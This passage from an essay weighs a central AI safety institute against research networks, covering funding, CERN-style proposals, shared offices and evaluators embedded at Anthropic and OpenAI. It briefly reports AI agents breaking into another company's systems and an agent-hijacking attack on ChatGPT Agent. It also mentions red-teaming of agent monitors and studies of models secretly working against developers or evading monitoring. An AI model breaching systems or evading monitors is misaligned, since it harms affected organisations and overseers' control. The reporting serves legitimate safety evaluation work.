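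Canada relies more on outside researchers. It set up the Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. The National Research Council leads the government's own projects, and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) runs a programme for scientists elsewhere. CIFAR has long specialised in connecting researchers who stay at their own universities.

Australia, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have also formed institutes, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Several countries with such bodies belong to a network that began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no central laboratory, and its members run joint tests from their own countries.

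| Body | Money | Where the research happens |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year, with £120 million more promised | Over 100 technical staff inside government |
| Alignment Project | Over £27 million in total | 60 projects in eight countries |
| US centre (CAISSI) | $10 million a year | A small unit of the Commerce Department |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Government laboratories, and universities through CIFAR |

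### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

People who want a single large institute often take CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as their model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed an equivalent for AI in a 2017 newspaper essay. He argued that university laboratories were too small for the hardest problems and that companies concentrated on narrow commercial ones. He was writing about AI research in general, as are many who have since used the phrase "CERN for AI".

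In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, mainly to stop developers from racing each other at the expense of safety. It would be a highly secure international body and the only organisation allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Studies of scientific teams are little help in judging this plan, because its success would depend on whether governments could enforce the monopoly.

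CERN is a poor example of a centre that puts everyone in one place. It employs about 2,500 people, but more than 10,000 scientists use its machines, and most of them have jobs at universities elsewhere. They share a collider because a second one would be too expensive. AI researchers also need expensive machines, but they can run an experiment on a distant computer as easily as on one in their own building. An AI safety institute modelled on CERN would therefore buy a lot of computing power and let most of its users stay at their own institutions.

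Other plans try to keep some of the benefits of both arrangements. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for a European centre with a main hub and smaller satellites. The think tank argued that Europe's money, computing power and talent were too scattered to produce advanced AI that people could trust. The Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe (CLAIRE), which began in 2018, wanted a network of existing laboratories with a shared central facility.

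The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS), from the same year, mostly connects research groups at existing institutions. Its founders wanted to stop Europe's best machine-learning researchers from leaving for America. Students in its PhD programme have supervisors in two countries and spend at least six months with the second. This is a sensible use of temporary co-location, since Waldinger found that the quality of a department affected PhD students much more than professors.

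### Shared offices in London and Berkeley

A cheaper way to bring researchers together is to rent them a shared office. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) and Constellation, in Berkeley, California, provide desks for several small safety organisations and for visiting researchers. The occupants keep their own employers, budgets and plans. The bioenergy institute in Emeryville also brought researchers together in one place, but they shared a budget and a research plan.

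If the results from Jussieu and Harvard carry over, these offices should help people find collaborators, which could be useful in a young field where many organisations have only a few researchers. The effect would be hard to measure, though, because the managers choose who gets a desk.

People who have lunch together every day may also come to agree about which risks matter, much as the neighbours at Jussieu came to read more of the same literature. This would be a problem if they also reviewed each other's grant applications. On the other hand, an organisation that dislikes a shared office can move out when its lease ends, whereas a government would find it much harder to reverse a decision to move 200 people into an institute.

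### Evaluators inside the companies

Companies own the most advanced models, so neither a public institute nor a shared office would by itself give researchers access to them. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, two leading developers promised to let outside researchers in. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed first, and Sam Altman of OpenAI then promised evaluators "employee-like access".

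Anthropic and OpenAI soon disagreed with the evaluators about publication. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters, cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

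Ten days later, Anthropic announced that it had given office space, company hardware and internal access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access, with METR at the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need approval to publish.

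OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. Transluce will examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. The two arrangements with the most published detail differ considerably:

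| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six | Six, for four months |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
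| Remedy | METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. If an employee contacts Apollo without prior approval, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

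The restriction on conversations would remove one of the main benefits of sharing a building. An evaluator who chats informally with an engineer may learn about a problem that nobody thought to report. But according to the announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of partners, but agrees that the programme falls short of the September promise.

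Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that METR's team at Anthropic has more freedom inside the company but can't share what it learns with METR colleagues, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects. A visiting chemist can usually take a new skill back to her own laboratory, but these six evaluators can take back much less. Embedding them therefore brings them closer to Anthropic's staff while distancing them from their METR colleagues.

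METR lists two short visits from 2026, one at each company, in which outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor internal AI agents. The researchers found new weaknesses both times. The longer placements are too recent to judge, and Apollo's four-month placement will run into 2027.

Embedded evaluators are also not necessarily independent. The companies choose them and can presumably stop inviting them. Anthropic named Faculty, which is owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already has a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

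Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it concedes that the parallel is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't choose them or turn them away. A public institute could place staff inside AI companies in the same way, but it would need legal powers to keep them there against a company's wishes.

### What different kinds of safety research need

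AI safety research covers jobs as different as proving theorems and trying to hack a computer network. The table lists what each of four common tasks seems to need. The entries are judgements, since nobody has measured these needs directly.

| | Conceptual alignment | Interpretability experiments | Dangerous-capability tests | Shared benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coupling | Tight within a small group, loose between groups | Moderate | Tight during a test | Loose once everyone agrees the rules |
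| Tacit knowledge | Judgement about which questions are worth asking | Moderate, since much of the method is in shared code | High | Low to moderate |
| Secure access | Rarely needed | Needed for companies' best models | Nearly always needed | Needed for hidden answers |
| Computing | Little | A lot for large models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Independence | Groups should try different assumptions | Others should be able to repeat the result | Evaluators must be free to report bad news | Developers shouldn't control their own scores |

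#### Conceptual alignment research

A researcher doing conceptual work might ask when a debate between two AI systems would help a human judge find the truth. She needs time, a whiteboard and one or two people who understand the problem. Distance may slightly reduce the number of good ideas a group has, so there is a reason to keep close collaborators together, but those collaborators don't need 90 other researchers in the building.

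The people a safety researcher would most like to talk to may be hard to persuade to relocate. The Alignment Project's advisers include computer scientists at Boston University, Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and the Université de Montréal, and a cognitive scientist at New York University. A new institute would struggle to hire all five, but it could invite them for two weeks each summer.

Conceptual alignment also has few researchers and little data to show which idea is right, and these are the conditions that make a variety of approaches most valuable. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, argued for "independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches" in Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. She said this when OpenAI was announcing a donation to a grant programme, but the point is sound. For this task, a network of small groups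 looks better than one institute.

#### Interpretability experiments

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out how it produces its answers. They might find a pattern of activity that appears when the model lies, suppress that pattern, and check whether the model lies less. Unlike a chemist with a fragile sample, they can send a colleague in another country an exact copy of the experiment.

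The amount of computing needed depends on the model's size. A model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on two processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A model with a trillion parameters would need at least 25 of these processors. Many university groups could afford two but not 25, although a funder could give them remote access to a shared machine.

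Getting permission to study the models is a harder problem. Some developers publish their models' parameters, so anyone can study them, but the parameters of the most advanced models are usually secret. Suppose a project needs 60 experiments on a secret model, one after another, and each takes a day. Researchers inside the company finish in 60 days. If an outside group has to wait three more days each time for the company to approve and run the experiment, it needs 240 days, even if its members all share one room.

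Goodfire's researchers will probably avoid much of this delay by working inside OpenAI. However, the main audience for their findings is OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. Public funders may achieve more by paying for experiments on published models, which any group can repeat, and for access to secret models when a finding needs to be checked on them. Neither kind of funding requires a single institute.

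#### Tests of dangerous capabilities

The case for bringing people together is much stronger for dangerous-capability tests, which check whether a model could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. The testers may have only a short time before the model's release, and some of what they learn would be dangerous to publish.

A test by the US centre, then called CAISI, shows how combining fields can help. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the centre's team included experts in both ordinary cyber security and the security of AI agents. They found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer, but at first thought nobody could exploit them. When they combined the weaknesses with a method of hijacking AI agents, the attack worked about half the time. Two separate teams might each have dismissed their half of the problem.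 OpenAI doesn't say whether the experts shared an office, so the example is better evidence for mixing specialists than for putting them in one building.

Each extra site adds a security risk. In August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that tests at two outside partners had gone beyond their intended boundaries. METR reported that thieves had stolen one of its access keys earlier in the year. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the thieves got no sensitive information. A large institute can afford full-time security staff, which a group of five probably can't.

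But a single evaluator can miss things. Suppose, with invented figures, that each site with a secret model has a 2% chance of leaking it in a year and a 70% chance of spotting a particular danger, and that the sites are independent:

| Sites | Chance that at least one leaks | Chance that at least one spots the danger |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 70% |
| 2 | 4% | 91% |
| 3 | 6% | 97% |
| 5 | 10% | 99.8% |

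On these figures, a second site improves detection much more than a fifth does, while each added site raises the risk of a leak by about two points. Two or three secure sites would be a reasonable choice unless a leak would be much worse than a missed danger. The benefit would be smaller if the sites used the same tests, because they would tend to miss the same dangers.

Evaluators also need to be free to publish what they find. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol remotely under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. But outside reviewers can be blunt, as when METR (2026) examined Anthropic's report on the risks of automated AI research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

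#### Shared benchmarks

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models. Researchers in different places can write the tasks separately and combine them later, as in the earlier example of five universities that measured 400 materials. AISI has made this easier by publishing Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use.

Agreeing on the testing rules is the difficult part. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. A laboratory that allows one attempt per task will report a score of about 20%, while one that allows ten and counts any success will report about 89%, because the chance of ten failures is 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. Sharing a building wouldn't help unless somebody noticed the difference.

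Evaluation rules have become more complicated as models have started to use tools and work through long tasks. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations treated a model as though it were only answering a user's question. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it found that its measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated some of the results. Evaluators at several sites would need to write down such decisions in detail and check that they all get the same score for the same model.

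A network should be able to manage that, especially if the international network of institutes acts as a forum. One trusted body would still have to keep some answers secret so that developers can't train their models on them, but this requires only a small secretariat, not a large institute.

### What one institute could do best

A single public institute would probably be most useful for dealing with companies. If each of the 60 groups in the Alignment Project wanted access to unreleased models from four developers, they would need 240 agreements, whereas one institute would need four. A developer may trust a government body with secrets that it would not give to 60 university groups. The US centre has only $10 million a year, but it has agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands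 Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

An institute with access to several companies can also compare their models, so it is more likely to notice if two companies' models fail in the same way. The AI Security Institute offers its researchers unreleased models from more than one developer. Embedded evaluators may not have that advantage, since one measure under discussion in October would have stopped anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

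The institute could also bring together people who would otherwise rarely meet. A virologist at a university has little reason to know anyone who studies how AI agents evade monitoring, and tests of biological risk may need both kinds of expertise. An institute with a steady budget could employ the virologist full-time and put her next to the people who run the tests. Its director could also protect rival approaches.

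For this to work, the institute would have to keep its staff, its access and its freedom to publish. AISI seems to have done so reasonably well so far. Its leaders include people who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it funds outside projects, so it doesn't have to employ everyone it wants to learn from.

### What a network could do best

The recent history of the US centre is the best argument against relying on one public body. A few decisions about its leadership and reporting lines left it without a permanent head, and the country's public reports on model safety stopped. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three of its senior officials as well, which a White House official justified by citing problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. One government can change the direction of a single institute very quickly, but it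 would have much more trouble redirecting 60 projects in eight countries.

A network also doesn't depend on one government for its money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026, seven times the US centre's annual budget, and it has publicly criticised a company that gives it access. But companies help fund the Alignment Project, and OpenAI provides about a fifth of the fund. A grantee who hopes for a second grant might hesitate to criticise a donor, even if the donor has no say in who gets the money.

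Most public AI safety research doesn't need a secure building. Universities can do conceptual research, experiments on published models and much of the work on benchmarks, and they already train the students the field will need later.

A network would need more central coordination than a list of grants provides. Somebody would have to arrange computing, negotiate access, spot duplicated work and bring people together regularly. AISI does some of this for its grantees. The cost would be modest. If 180 researchers met twice a year, at an invented price of £1,500 per person per meeting, the meetings would cost £540,000 a year, little more than one average grant.

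### Where the comparison with energy laboratories fails

The energy centres could grow their own poplars and make their own catalysts, but a public AI safety institute can't build models comparable to the most advanced commercial ones without spending far more than any current public safety budget. Whether they work at one site or many, its researchers will depend on companies for the models they most need to study. This is why placing evaluators inside companies is a serious alternative, and why the energy centres offer no close equivalent to this.

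A safety institute would also have a different relationship with industry. Westinghouse, a partner in the nuclear simulation Hub, wanted the software to work, so its aims were much the same as the researchers'. An AI company may want help finding a fault but not want the public to hear about it. Industrial "integrators" improved the Hub's work, but their counterparts at a safety institute would have a conflict of interest if they decided which findings it could publish.

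AI safety research may also move too fast for some lessons from the energy centres to apply. A Hub had five years to pursue one goal, whereas METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 and was testing Claude Opus 5.5 by September. At Jussieu, researchers who became neighbours took two years or more to start publishing together more often. A new institute whose staff had never met might need that long to build partnerships, and by then the models it had planned to study would be obsolete. This favours expanding teams that already work well, wherever they are, over moving everyone to a new site.

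Success is also harder to recognise in safety research than in energy research. The energy centres could point to a better battery or a cheaper way to make fuel. A safety institute that persuades a company to delay a dangerous model may have only a confidential letter as evidence. If it tests a model and finds nothing wrong, the model may be safe or the test may have been too weak. A funder would therefore find it even harder than the Department of Energy did to tell whether one institute or a network was doing better.
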